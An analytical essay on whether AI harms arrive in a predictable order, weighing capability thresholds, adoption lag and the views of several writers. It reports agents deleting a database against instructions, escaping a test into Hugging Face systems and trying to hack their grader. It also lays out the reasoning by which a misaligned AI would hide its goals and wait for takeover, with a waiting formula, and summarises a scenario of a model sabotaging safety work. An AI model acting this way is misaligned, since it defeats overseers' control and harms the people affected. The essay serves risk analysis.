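# Do AI harms arrive in a predictable order? Security failures, social disruption and catastrophe

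## What it means to say AI harms come in an order

Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect its harms to arrive in a set order: first computer security failures, then disruption of work and public life, then catastrophe. Others think a catastrophe could come with few smaller harms before it, or that the smaller harms would add up to a catastrophe.

People use beliefs about the order of AI harms to decide what to prepare for first. A government that expects security failures first will pay for network defence now and leave unemployment insurance or pandemic planning for later. These beliefs also affect whether waiting seems safe. A company that expects small accidents before any large one can plan to watch for them and tighten its safeguards when they happen. That plan offers no protection if the large accident comes first. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a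 review of the evidence for policymakers, describes the dilemma in a passage quoted by IISD, a sustainable-development institute: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Waiting is much less risky if lesser harms reliably come first.

### The three classes of harm

A security failure occurs when AI carries out, or makes easier, a breach, an attack or an unauthorised action involving computer systems. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, deleted a company's live database although its user had asked it to pause changes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by specialists from Chinese and foreign institutions, includes the case.

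Social disruption is large harm to employment, institutions, public information or trust that comes from the use of AI across society. A possible example is South Korea, where employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs. The World Internet Conference, which takes these figures from the Bank of Korea, adds that the bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in hiring. A fall in youth employment is hard to place in any sequence of harms because, unlike the deletion of a database, it has no single date or known cause.

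Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million deaths or worse, for example a pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with AI's help. "Existential catastrophe" is narrower and means extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold for catastrophe at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, and their examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies. By that definition, a large enough social disruption is already a catastrophe, so it makes little sense to ask which came first.

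Misuse and loss of control are ways a harm can come about, and either can lead to any of the three classes of harm. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. For example, a criminal could release a pathogen, and in principle an AI system could too. "Misuse will come before loss of control" and "security failures will come before catastrophe" are therefore separate predictions, and either could be true without the other.

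Two more terms help with dates. A capability threshold is the level of AI ability at which a given harm first becomes possible. For loss of control in its strong form, the International AI Safety Report lists the abilities to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Diffusion lag is the time between a capability existing and people using it widely enough to have a given effect. Roughly,

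date of harm = date AI reaches the capability threshold + diffusion lag.

A break-in needs only one capable attacker, so it can follow the necessary AI capability within days, but mass unemployment needs thousands of employers to reorganise their work. Suppose AI could do most clerical jobs in 2027 but employers took eight years to adopt it, while AI that could design a pathogen arrived in 2030 and someone used it to cause a pandemic within a year. The pandemic would come in 2031 and the unemployment in 2035, even though the unemployment had the lower capability threshold.

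Slow diffusion can still lead to sudden harm. Chin gives the example of 6 May 2010, when American share indices collapsed and rebounded within half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value. The move to automated high-frequency trading that made this possible had taken years.

### Four claims that go under one name

Someone who says that security failures come before catastrophe may mean that they start earlier. The onset of a class of harm is the first year *t* in which *h*(*t*) ≥ *s*, where *h*(*t*) is the amount of that harm in year *t* and *s* is a chosen threshold. Raising *s* can delay the onset but never bring it forward. A single break-in is enough for a security failure, while a catastrophe needs a million deaths, so part of the usual ordering follows from the choice of thresholds rather than from evidence about AI.

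The same sentence may instead refer to peaks, the years in which *h*(*t*) is greatest. Security failures could start first and still do most of their damage last, if defenders keep pace for a decade and then fall behind. The peak matters more than the onset to someone dividing a budget over twenty years, but less to someone deciding what to prepare for next year. A peak is harder to use as a guide, since nobody can identify it until the harm has been falling for some time.

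A causal claim is stronger than either. It holds that the earlier harm brings about the later one or makes it more likely, as when thieves steal a model and a buyer uses it to design a weapon. But one harm can come before another without causing it. Better models might lead to both break-ins and engineered pandemics, with the break-ins arriving sooner because they require less skill. If break-ins lead to the catastrophe, stopping them helps to prevent it. If better models cause both, stopping the break-ins is still worthwhile in itself, but it leaves the larger danger in place and may remove a warning shot, a limited harm or near miss that people recognise as evidence of worse to come.

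The last claim is that someone could have stated the order in advance. This requires committing beforehand to the classes of harm, their sizes and the way of counting them, because anyone can list events by date after they happen.

### One set of events, three orders

A hypothetical country shows how much these choices matter. Over eight years, it suffers losses from AI-enabled break-ins and AI-driven unemployment. In the sixth year, a pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen kills two million people.

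| Year | Security failures ($ billion) | Social disruption ($ billion) | Deaths in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | 2 million |
| 7 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

If a class of loss begins when it first reaches $1 billion in a year, security failures begin in year 1, social disruption in year 3 and catastrophe in year 6, which is the order most people have in mind. If the threshold is $50 billion, social disruption begins in year 4 and security failures in year 5, and catastrophe is still last. If the classes are ordered by when they peak, social disruption comes first in year 5, then catastrophe in year 6 and security failures in year 7. Chin's threshold for catastrophe is several million deaths, so the country's two million may not qualify, in which case it has had no catastrophe.

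The dates don't show whether one harm caused another. The layoffs of year 4 may have emptied the public laboratories that would have caught the outbreak, or a small group may have made the pathogen with a model that was never stolen, and would have done so even with full employment. An adviser who wrote "security failures first" before year 1 would be right about onset at $1 billion and wrong on the other two counts.

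Official thresholds differ in this way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2011 US government risk assessment in which a cyberattack on physical infrastructure counted as a national-level event once direct losses passed $100 million, but an attack on data counted only once they reached $1 billion. An analyst using these figures could conclude that serious attacks on power grids began before serious data theft, even if losses from both had grown at the same rate.

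### Harms that belong to two classes

An AI agent that breaks into a computer system on its own initiative has caused a security failure and, in a small way, escaped its operators' control. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes both the compromised systems and behaviour at odds with the goals the models had been given. A timeline of AI harms should count such an event as both a security failure and a loss of control, on the same date. Counting it as only one would make that kind of harm seem to have come first, when the two happened together.

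Whether loss of control has already begun depends on how it is defined. Stix and colleagues, who work at the evaluation group Apollo Research, compare two definitions that came out of wide consultation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues say loss of control has arguably begun under this definition, since models already cheat on tests and one deleted a production database against instructions. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues find it implausible that any system on the market meets that condition.

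Their own answer is to distinguish degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived three levels. "Deviation" causes some harm, below a threshold they set at about $1.4 billion (the American data-attack figure adjusted for inflation), and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction, the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios. These levels are useful because they let one call an agent's break-in a small loss of control without suggesting that the worst has begun. But they measure severity and persistence, and an AI system would not have to pass through the lower levels to reach the highest.

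### What risk taxonomies record about time

Researchers have published dozens of classifications of AI risk, and some include a field for time or order. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built the largest collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository, by extracting 1,612 risks from 65 earlier taxonomies (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) put the total above 1,700 and added Chin's paper to the sources. The repository codes each risk by who causes it, whether they intend it, and its "timing", which means the stage in a product's life when the risk arises. Of the risks in the 65 taxonomies, 13% arise before deployment, 62% arise after it, and 25% have no clear stage. Phishing and a machine takeover can both be coded as "post-deployment", so the field doesn't show which would come first.

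The repository also sorts risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Some subdomains match the classes used here fairly well, such as security vulnerabilities and attacks, and rising inequality with declining job quality. Another combines cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm, so the supposed beginning and end of the sequence fall under one heading. Slattery and colleagues state that their domains are not mutually exclusive, but they file each risk under only the most relevant one, so the coding does not record overlaps. A later survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adopted the 24 subdomains on the understanding that they had been designed to be mutually exclusive. The experts rated all of them over the same five-year horizon, so the ratings cannot show which harms they expected sooner.

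Other taxonomies use time-related terms in different senses. *Astra* (2026) uses "timing" for whether a risk originates in development, deployment or use. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which deals with emotional harm to users, uses "temporality" for the length of a person's exposure, from a single exchange to prolonged use.

Chin comes closer, with a dimension called "order", but it measures causal distance. A first-order effect follows directly from AI and a second-order effect follows from a first-order one, as when automation causes mass unemployment and the unemployment then causes political instability. This implies a sequence within one chain, because the instability cannot come before the unemployment that produces it, but not between separate chains. Chin's summary table rates five of six catastrophic risks as first-order, including cyber offence and sudden loss of control, and only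 geopolitical risk as second-order. The paper is inconsistent about gradual loss of control, which is "variable" in the text and first-order in the table. Chin also cites an older scheme that sorts global catastrophic risks by the level of AI involved (narrow, young or mature). That scheme orders risks by capability threshold and leaves out diffusion lag. It also leaves out the lesser harms that are supposed to come first, since every entry in it is a catastrophe.

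The World Internet Conference's report looks most like a timetable. It covers five areas of risk and finds that crime and misuse, damage to public information, and failures of critical systems already cause considerable harm, that effects on employment and education are building up gradually, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. These findings describe the evidence as of November 2026. A danger with unknown triggers could be decades away or come next. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing systems for dangerous capabilities before they go into use.

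## Arguments that security failures come first and catastrophe last

People who expect security failures first and catastrophe last have three separate reasons, which they often don't distinguish. The first is about how capable AI must be to cause each harm, the second is about how long organisations take to adopt AI, and the third is about what AI will do to institutions before it surpasses human ability. Each supports only part of the usual order, and the arguments about adoption and institutions rest on opposite assumptions about how fast society changes.

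### Harms that need more capable AI should come later

Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, ranks the harms he fears by how capable a model each requires. He studies attacks on AI models, and he wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining the AI company Anthropic. Phishing, or tricking people into handing over passwords or money, requires models little better than those of March 2025. Mass surveillance requires slightly better models, and mass unemployment requires much better ones. Only models that outdo humans at basically every task would let one person cause mass deaths, for example with a biological weapon. He puts "Doom", his word for existential catastrophe, at the far end of the scale.

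Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. Each harm becomes possible only once AI reaches a certain level of ability.
2. Phishing needs the lowest level, followed by surveillance, mass unemployment, mass harm by individuals, and Doom.
3. AI improves slowly enough for the harms at one level to happen before it reaches the next.
4. So the harms arrive in that order, with Doom "strictly after" the others.

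Phishing comes early because it needs cheap labour more than rare skill. To write a convincing personal email, a criminal has to research the victim for hours or days, which pays only when the victim is rich. A model can do the research in minutes, and Carlini estimates that the cost of using models fell 100-fold in three years. Surveillance gets cheaper in the same way, since a government no longer needs a team of people to follow each dissident.

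The argument depends on progress being slow enough for people to use each level of ability before AI reaches much higher ones. If ability is a single quantity *a*(*t*) that only rises, it must pass a low level before a high one at any speed, but a harm doesn't happen the moment it becomes possible. If AI went from being capable of phishing to being capable of world domination within a week, few criminals and no employers would have had time to use the abilities in between. Carlini calls this a "fast takeoff" and thinks it unlikely, but he accepts that his argument "falls apart" if it happens. He writes that something very bad might still come first, but nobody would have time to react to it.

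Even if progress is slow, ranking harms by the ability they require gives only the order in which models become capable of them. When the harms occur also depends on how long the technology takes to spread. Carlini himself describes such a delay at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The company had been in business for a decade when its weekly trips rose from 10,000 to 150,000 in the year to November 2024, and he calculated that it would need at least three more years of equally fast growth to overtake Uber. He also gives at least a 10% chance that American unemployment passes 10% within five years if nobody intervenes. He gives no date for a biological attack, which needs better models but not widespread adoption, so he leaves open whether it would come before or after such a rise in unemployment.

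Security failures also span a wider range of AI ability than the ranking suggests. Carlini mentions models that could find unknown flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most servers, or discover a fast way to factor the large numbers on which much encryption depends. He sets these attacks aside as obviously dangerous and concentrates on phishing. The attacks he sets aside would require far more capable models than phishing does, and perhaps more capable models than mass unemployment would. His ranking therefore supports only the claim that the easiest security failures come first.

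Some of the harms on Carlini's list do not fit on a rising scale. Companies already use models to screen tenants and job applicants, and rejected applicants cannot challenge the models' mistakes. Carlini can imagine this causing a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. The harm occurs because a model is good enough for a company to use but not good enough to do the job well, so better models might reduce it.

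### If ability is uneven, there is no single scale

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a similar order over a much shorter period. He had concluded from the company's model Claude Mythos Preview that leading models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" these cyber risks, and that serious "autonomy" risks, from AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, "may not be far behind".

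This is the order in which the risks arise, and an actual attack may come much later. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei noted that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, some of them for state espionage, but AI-led biological attacks had not. He also bet that nobody would carry out a biological attack the instant it became widely possible. People with the skill to release a plague usually have careers and much to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. AI could supply the skill, but many of those people would still lack the patience for a project that takes months. Motive could therefore delay biological harm until years after cyber harm, even if AI made both possible at the same time. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because one determined group would be enough to carry out an attack.

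Both rankings assume that AI's ability in different fields rises more or less together. According to *The Problem*, an essay that warns about superintelligence, people should instead expect weak AIs to mix subhuman and superhuman skills. Each harm would then become possible when an AI is good enough at the particular skills it requires. Suppose that guiding an amateur through making a pathogen requires scores of at least 70 in biology and 40 in reliability, while replacing most office clerks requires 10 in biology and 80 in reliability. A model with 75 in biology and 50 in reliability could help to cause a pandemic but could not replace the clerks, while a model with 30 and 85 could replace the clerks but not help with the pathogen. The order of the two harms therefore depends on which skill developers improve first.

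Part of the ranking holds despite this. If harm *A* requires no more of any skill than harm *B* does, then any AI that can cause *B* can also cause *A*, so *A* becomes possible no later than *B* whichever way AI develops. Phishing and takeover plausibly meet this condition, because an AI system able to seize power against human resistance could surely write a deceptive email. Mass unemployment and engineered pandemics don't, since a model could be excellent at virology but unreliable at clerical work. The order is therefore much better supported at the two ends of Carlini's scale than in the middle.

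There is also evidence for a common scale. Amodei points out that models get predictably better at nearly every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. A single scale may be a fair approximation over a decade. It is less useful for predicting the order of two thresholds a year apart, which depends partly on commercial decisions. According to Amodei, companies learn from tests and customers what each released model does badly, collect tasks of that kind and train the next model on them. A skill that many customers pay for may then improve before one that few use.

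The order of harms also depends on what developers block. Anthropic added a biological weapons filter to its models in mid-2025, months before cyberattacks became its most visible worry with Mythos Preview. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the chance of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and test, while the chance of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back. If a company guards well against biological misuse but badly against hacking, cyber harm will come first even if the model is equally capable of both.

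The break-in at Hugging Face in July was an early test of the order Amodei had predicted in June. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading it. A small autonomy failure had happened while the biological risk was still a forecast. This doesn't refute him, because he had predicted "serious" autonomy risks, and the break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he now feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. If that happened before any biological attack, the last two steps of his order would be reversed.

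### Attackers do not wait for organisations to change

Another argument for putting security failures first relies only on the diffusion lag. It comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists whose *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written in May 2026 for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that companies have to build products around a new capability, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators before it affects employment. An attacker, they write, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

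They use this distinction to explain why the two problems need different treatment, and they don't offer it as a timetable. It yields an order with one more premise, the third below:

1. AI causes mass unemployment only after many organisations have changed how they work, which is slow.
2. Attackers can use a new capability without waiting for those changes.
3. AI becomes useful for serious attacks no later, or not much later, than it becomes able to do most jobs.
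4. So harm from AI-enabled attacks begins before mass unemployment does.

A fraud gang can switch to a better model on the day it comes out, but a bank that wants to replace its call centre with the same model first has to connect it to customers' accounts, test it, and decide who is liable for its mistakes.

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that the costs of AI-enabled attack and defence may favour the attacker. The medium-term effect, according to the study, depends on who can get the most advanced tools, on computing power and on economic incentives. A criminal without access to the best model has to wait for a similar one that anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate this delay at a few months at most, which is short compared with the time an economy needs to reorganise.

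Kapoor and Narayanan say how much damage attackers do depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download one, but they came to be used mainly for defence because the people who maintain a system have better access to it than outsiders do. In the early days of the internet, however, before defenders caught up, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

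Most defenders are organisations, and organisations adopt technology slowly, which makes a period when attackers are ahead more likely with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI for its paperwork may take as long to adopt it for network security, and attackers will have the new tools throughout. Slow adoption postpones unemployment and leaves more victims exposed in the meantime, which strengthens the case that security failures start first.

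The argument covers economic harm but not every kind of social disruption, because individuals can change their habits without an organisation's approval. Carlini lists students relying on language models instead of learning among the harms that had already begun by early 2025. If this harm grew large enough to damage education as an institution, that damage could arrive as early as a wave of cyberattacks.

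The argument doesn't put catastrophe last either. Someone who releases an engineered virus is also an attacker, and doesn't have to wait for employers to reorganise. If this were the only source of delay, an engineered pandemic could come well before mass unemployment. Kapoor and Narayanan point to other sources of delay: an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical skills that written instructions don't convey. How long these steps delay an attacker depends on laboratories and suppliers. Amodei is less confident that they will be an obstacle. He cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus, and he expects models to coach people through practical problems much as a technical support line does. Kapoor and Narayanan also want better screening of DNA orders, so they agree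 with Amodei that the barrier needs strengthening.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss loss of control separately in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay prompted by the Hugging Face break-in and similar events. Agents can escape from a test whether or not other companies have adopted AI, as agents at OpenAI did inside the company that built them. The level of adoption may still limit what escaped agents can do, because an AI system that already runs payments and power stations can affect more than one that runs on its developer's own computers. To that extent, slow adoption would delay the worst forms of loss of control, but it would do little to delay an engineered pandemic.

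### Thompson's objection, and what Anthropic's lists missed

The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts the economic half of Kapoor and Narayanan's view. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists, whose work had looked easy to automate, were growing in number and earning more. He disagrees with them about danger. In Kapoor and Narayanan's account of his argument, every general-purpose technology brings new risks that are hard to predict from earlier patterns, and AI is stranger still because some of its risks emerge without even its developers knowing. He concludes that AI is abnormal and that governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

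Thompson's objection doesn't change the view that attacks come before job losses, but it makes the next harm harder to predict. If developers cannot foresee what a model will be able to do, a model they expect to be better at hacking might also turn out to be better at virology. Thompson also sets out the case for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60%. Dangerous abilities might then appear close together, leaving little time between a lesser harm and a greater one.

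Kapoor and Narayanan reply that society should become more resilient by finding and fixing flaws, screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help wherever an attack comes from, whereas restrictions on AI companies gain a few months at most. This is a serious answer about what governments should do, but it doesn't address the point about order, because a defence that works against many harms is especially useful when nobody knows which will come next.

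Amodei's account of Anthropic's own safety rules supports Thompson here. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that sets safety requirements for models the company has yet to build. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei warns that with a fixed list like this, 95% of the effort will very likely go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while "some of the biggest sources of risk" are missing. He admits that Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own frameworks. He doesn't name the missing risks, so nobody can check where they would have fallen in the sequence. But the company had every reason to get its list right and knew its own models better than outsiders did. Anyone predicting the order of harms has to start from a similar list and can't place a risk that the list omits. Amodei also says in his January essay that there may be risks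 he hasn't considered.

### Institutions give way before superintelligence exists

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, puts social disruption ahead of catastrophe for another reason. In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), he argues that the main danger from AI is the collapse of states under very rapid economic change. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive only after that change had begun. His argument has these steps:

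1. AI that is no better than human experts, or not even that good, is enough to upend the economy and existing institutions.
2. Superintelligence requires further progress beyond that level.
3. The upheaval is well under way before that further progress is complete.
4. So social disruption comes before any catastrophe that superintelligence causes.

Hammond supports the first step by observing that once AI equals every human expert, people can copy it into billions of artificial workers. He refers to the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth, which in its usual form gives output as *Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. Hammond acknowledges that capital will be the limit, which is hard to reconcile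 with his picture of 5,000 years of economic history squeezed into "a couple months". The artificial workers would need computers to run on and factories and laboratories to work with, all of which take time to build.

Hammond's argument depends on the third step. In the first two, Hammond claims only that superintelligence requires more ability than social upheaval does, which is the same kind of ranking as Carlini's. For upheaval to come first, society must change faster than AI progresses from expert level to superintelligence. Suppose AI reaches expert level in 2028 and superintelligence in 2031. If AI takes two years to upend institutions, the upheaval comes in 2030 and Hammond is right. If it takes ten, the upheaval comes in 2038, seven years after superintelligence.

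Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons to expect the longer period. The workflows, products and regulations that slow job losses in their account would also slow Hammond's transition. Combining the two arguments gives the full sequence of security failures, social disruption and catastrophe only if adoption is slow enough that attackers use AI before employers do, but fast enough that employers use it before superintelligence arrives. The last stretch of AI progress would therefore have to be even slower than adoption. In the example, superintelligence would have to arrive after 2038.

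Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, considers a rapid rise to superintelligence possible but leans towards a process of years at least. His reasons are the need for research breakthroughs, the time it takes to build computing capacity, and economic obstacles to putting human-level AI to work. If AI companies need income from customers to pay for the next model, slow adoption would delay superintelligence as well as unemployment. That would help Hammond's argument that social upheaval comes before superintelligence.

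Like the attackers, AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have it, in their case for their own research, however slowly everyone else adopts it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. Faster research brings superintelligence closer without making banks or ministries adopt AI any sooner. It also weakens Carlini's assumption that AI will spend a long time at each level.

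Amodei's own forecasts don't fit Hammond's order. In January 2026 he thought "powerful AI" could be as little as one or two years away. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In 2025 he forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office work in one to five years. He says he chose the longer range because some companies will take years to adopt AI, and that such delays "merely buy us time". On those dates, AI that he considers a danger to civilisation could exist before much of the job loss had happened. The gap might be small, though, because he expects firms to adopt AI faster than any earlier technology and start-ups to replace those that don't. In early 2026 he also agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs.

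Hammond could answer that he only requires the upheaval to be under way, and that institutions can come under strain before unemployment rises. For example, people can flood a court with machine-written claims without any employer changing how it works. But the only mechanism he describes is economic, so he would need a separate argument to show that upheaval could come faster through courts or elections.

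Hammond's conclusion also covers only catastrophes that need superintelligence. Amodei fears that AI could give the skills of a trained virologist to an otherwise ordinary person who wants to kill. By Hammond's account, AI would reach that level at the start of the economic transition, when it matches human experts. A pandemic started by such a person could come before artificial workers had displaced many people.

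## Arguments that catastrophe could come without earlier harms

Ranking harms by the ability they require shows when AI could first cause each one, but not what people would notice beforehand. An AI system able to seize power might hide that ability, and its developers might build it before many people had used anything like it. Safety measures could also remove warning signs by preventing the small failures that would otherwise have come first.

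### An AI system that waits

An AI system that wanted power would have a reason to behave well while it was still weak. The argument has four steps:

1. The system has a goal that its developers would remove if they knew about it.
2. It can foresee that they would retrain it or shut it down after a failed bid for power.
3. Its chances improve as it becomes more capable and people trust it with more.
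4. So it does best to behave well until it is likely to succeed.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said in an online debate in the early 2020s that by default he expected no warning shot for deception before a catastrophe. He counted only cases where a deployed model caused obvious real-world harm by deceiving people, not deception found in laboratory tests. He reasoned that a model with the goal of taking over could wait until it was able to. Waiting would be easier still for models that can detect when they are being tested, as some now can.

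Whether waiting is the better strategy for the system depends on how long it is likely to last. Suppose an attempt now would succeed with probability *p*, a later attempt would succeed with probability *q*, and the developers will replace or retrain the system in the meantime with probability *r*. Waiting is better if (1 − *r*) × *q* > *p*. With *p* = 5%, *q* = 90% and *r* = 50%, waiting gives a 45% chance of success, compared with 5% for acting now. But if *r* = 96%, waiting gives only a 3.6% chance, so acting now is better.

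The best reply to Hubinger is that weaker or less patient systems would try first and fail. AI companies replace their models often, so a system that waits may lose its chance. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he thinks a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay inside its company than to escape. He thinks the case for escaping is strongest for an AI that cannot pass its goals on to its successor, because it will lose either way.

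There would also be many systems, some of which might misjudge their chances of success. If 100 systems each had an independent 3% chance of making a premature attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. That chance would be far lower if most of the systems were copies of one model, because copies would tend to make the same choice.

Another researcher in the debate disagreed with Hubinger and expected most kinds of warning. Assuming that AI would improve without sudden jumps, and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage, the researcher gave a 90% chance of a crime such as embezzlement by an AI that runs a company, 60% of a major attack such as secretly blowing up a building, and 20% of a failed attempt to take over the world. So even someone who disagreed with Hubinger thought the clearest warning, a failed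 takeover, was unlikely. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this researcher's view, since the agents attacked a real company's systems and people found out. It is weaker evidence about a system with longer plans, which would have had more reason to hold back.

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, doubts that an AI system's failed attempt to cause harm would convince anyone of the danger. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* he argues that a weak system's attempt will look amateurish or even endearing, like a small child's threat to kill an adult. His main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People knew it couldn't carry out the threats, so they laughed at them and shared them, and Microsoft patched the behaviour as a minor bug. Branwen calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing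 terrible happens in one, so anyone who wants to carry on can take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. He says people treat the nuclear near misses of the Cold War in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who want to halt the development of superintelligence, answer "maybe" to the question in their title, *Will there be warning shots?* They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any clear disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker AI. Even a severe disaster, they suggest, might speed up AI development. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that devastates the population. AI companies might conclude that the real danger was bad people, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter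 model would have detected the trick.

They also doubt that AI companies could learn from an accident as NASA did from the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. An AI company could retrain a model that misbehaved, but as of August 2025 it couldn't find out exactly what had gone wrong inside it.

Of these writers, only Hubinger makes a claim about order. Branwen expects early failures that people dismiss, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for early disasters that people misread, so in both cases the lesser harm still comes first. The terrorist attack that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine could itself be a catastrophe by the threshold of a million deaths, in which case catastrophic misuse would come before loss of control. But if everyone ignores the first accident, a company that planned to tighten its safeguards in response is no better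 off than if there had been no accident. The record of incidents can help show whether companies have in fact changed their conduct after them.

### Dangerous systems inside the laboratory

When an AI company uses a new model to speed up its own research, its private models pull further ahead of the ones it has released. Suppose a company releases each model six months after finishing it. If its research speeds up tenfold, that delay puts the public five years behind at the ordinary pace of progress. The company could then be using a dangerous system while everyone else was still getting used to a much weaker one.

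*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that follows this process month by month at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario has two endings, and the authors thought the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing against China was the more likely. These are its main events up to 2028:

| Date | Best model inside OpenBrain | Best OpenBrain model on sale | What happens |
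|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain had kept in-house |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | AI outdoes the best human programmers |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | Companies almost stop hiring new programmers |
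| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | Agent-4 outdoes all humans at AI research and is secretly sabotaging safety work |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | Someone leaks the evidence, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Agent-3-mini and small models that Agent-5 designed | Humans probably have their last chance to stay in control |
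| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 | Agent-5 | People lose their jobs across the economy while output soars |

Two years later, in mid-2030, an AI that now controls both the American and Chinese systems releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and almost everyone dies.

Some harms do come first, but they are small compared with what follows. The theft may not count as a security failure in the sense used here, because the spies use an insider's legitimate access and AI has no stated part in the attack. The harms that experts had warned of most, including AI-made biological weapons, mass disinformation and stock-market crashes, "never materialized". By December 2027 people therefore dismiss anyone who warns about Agent-5. The absence of earlier harm helps to bring on the catastrophe, contrary to the hopes of a company waiting for small accidents.

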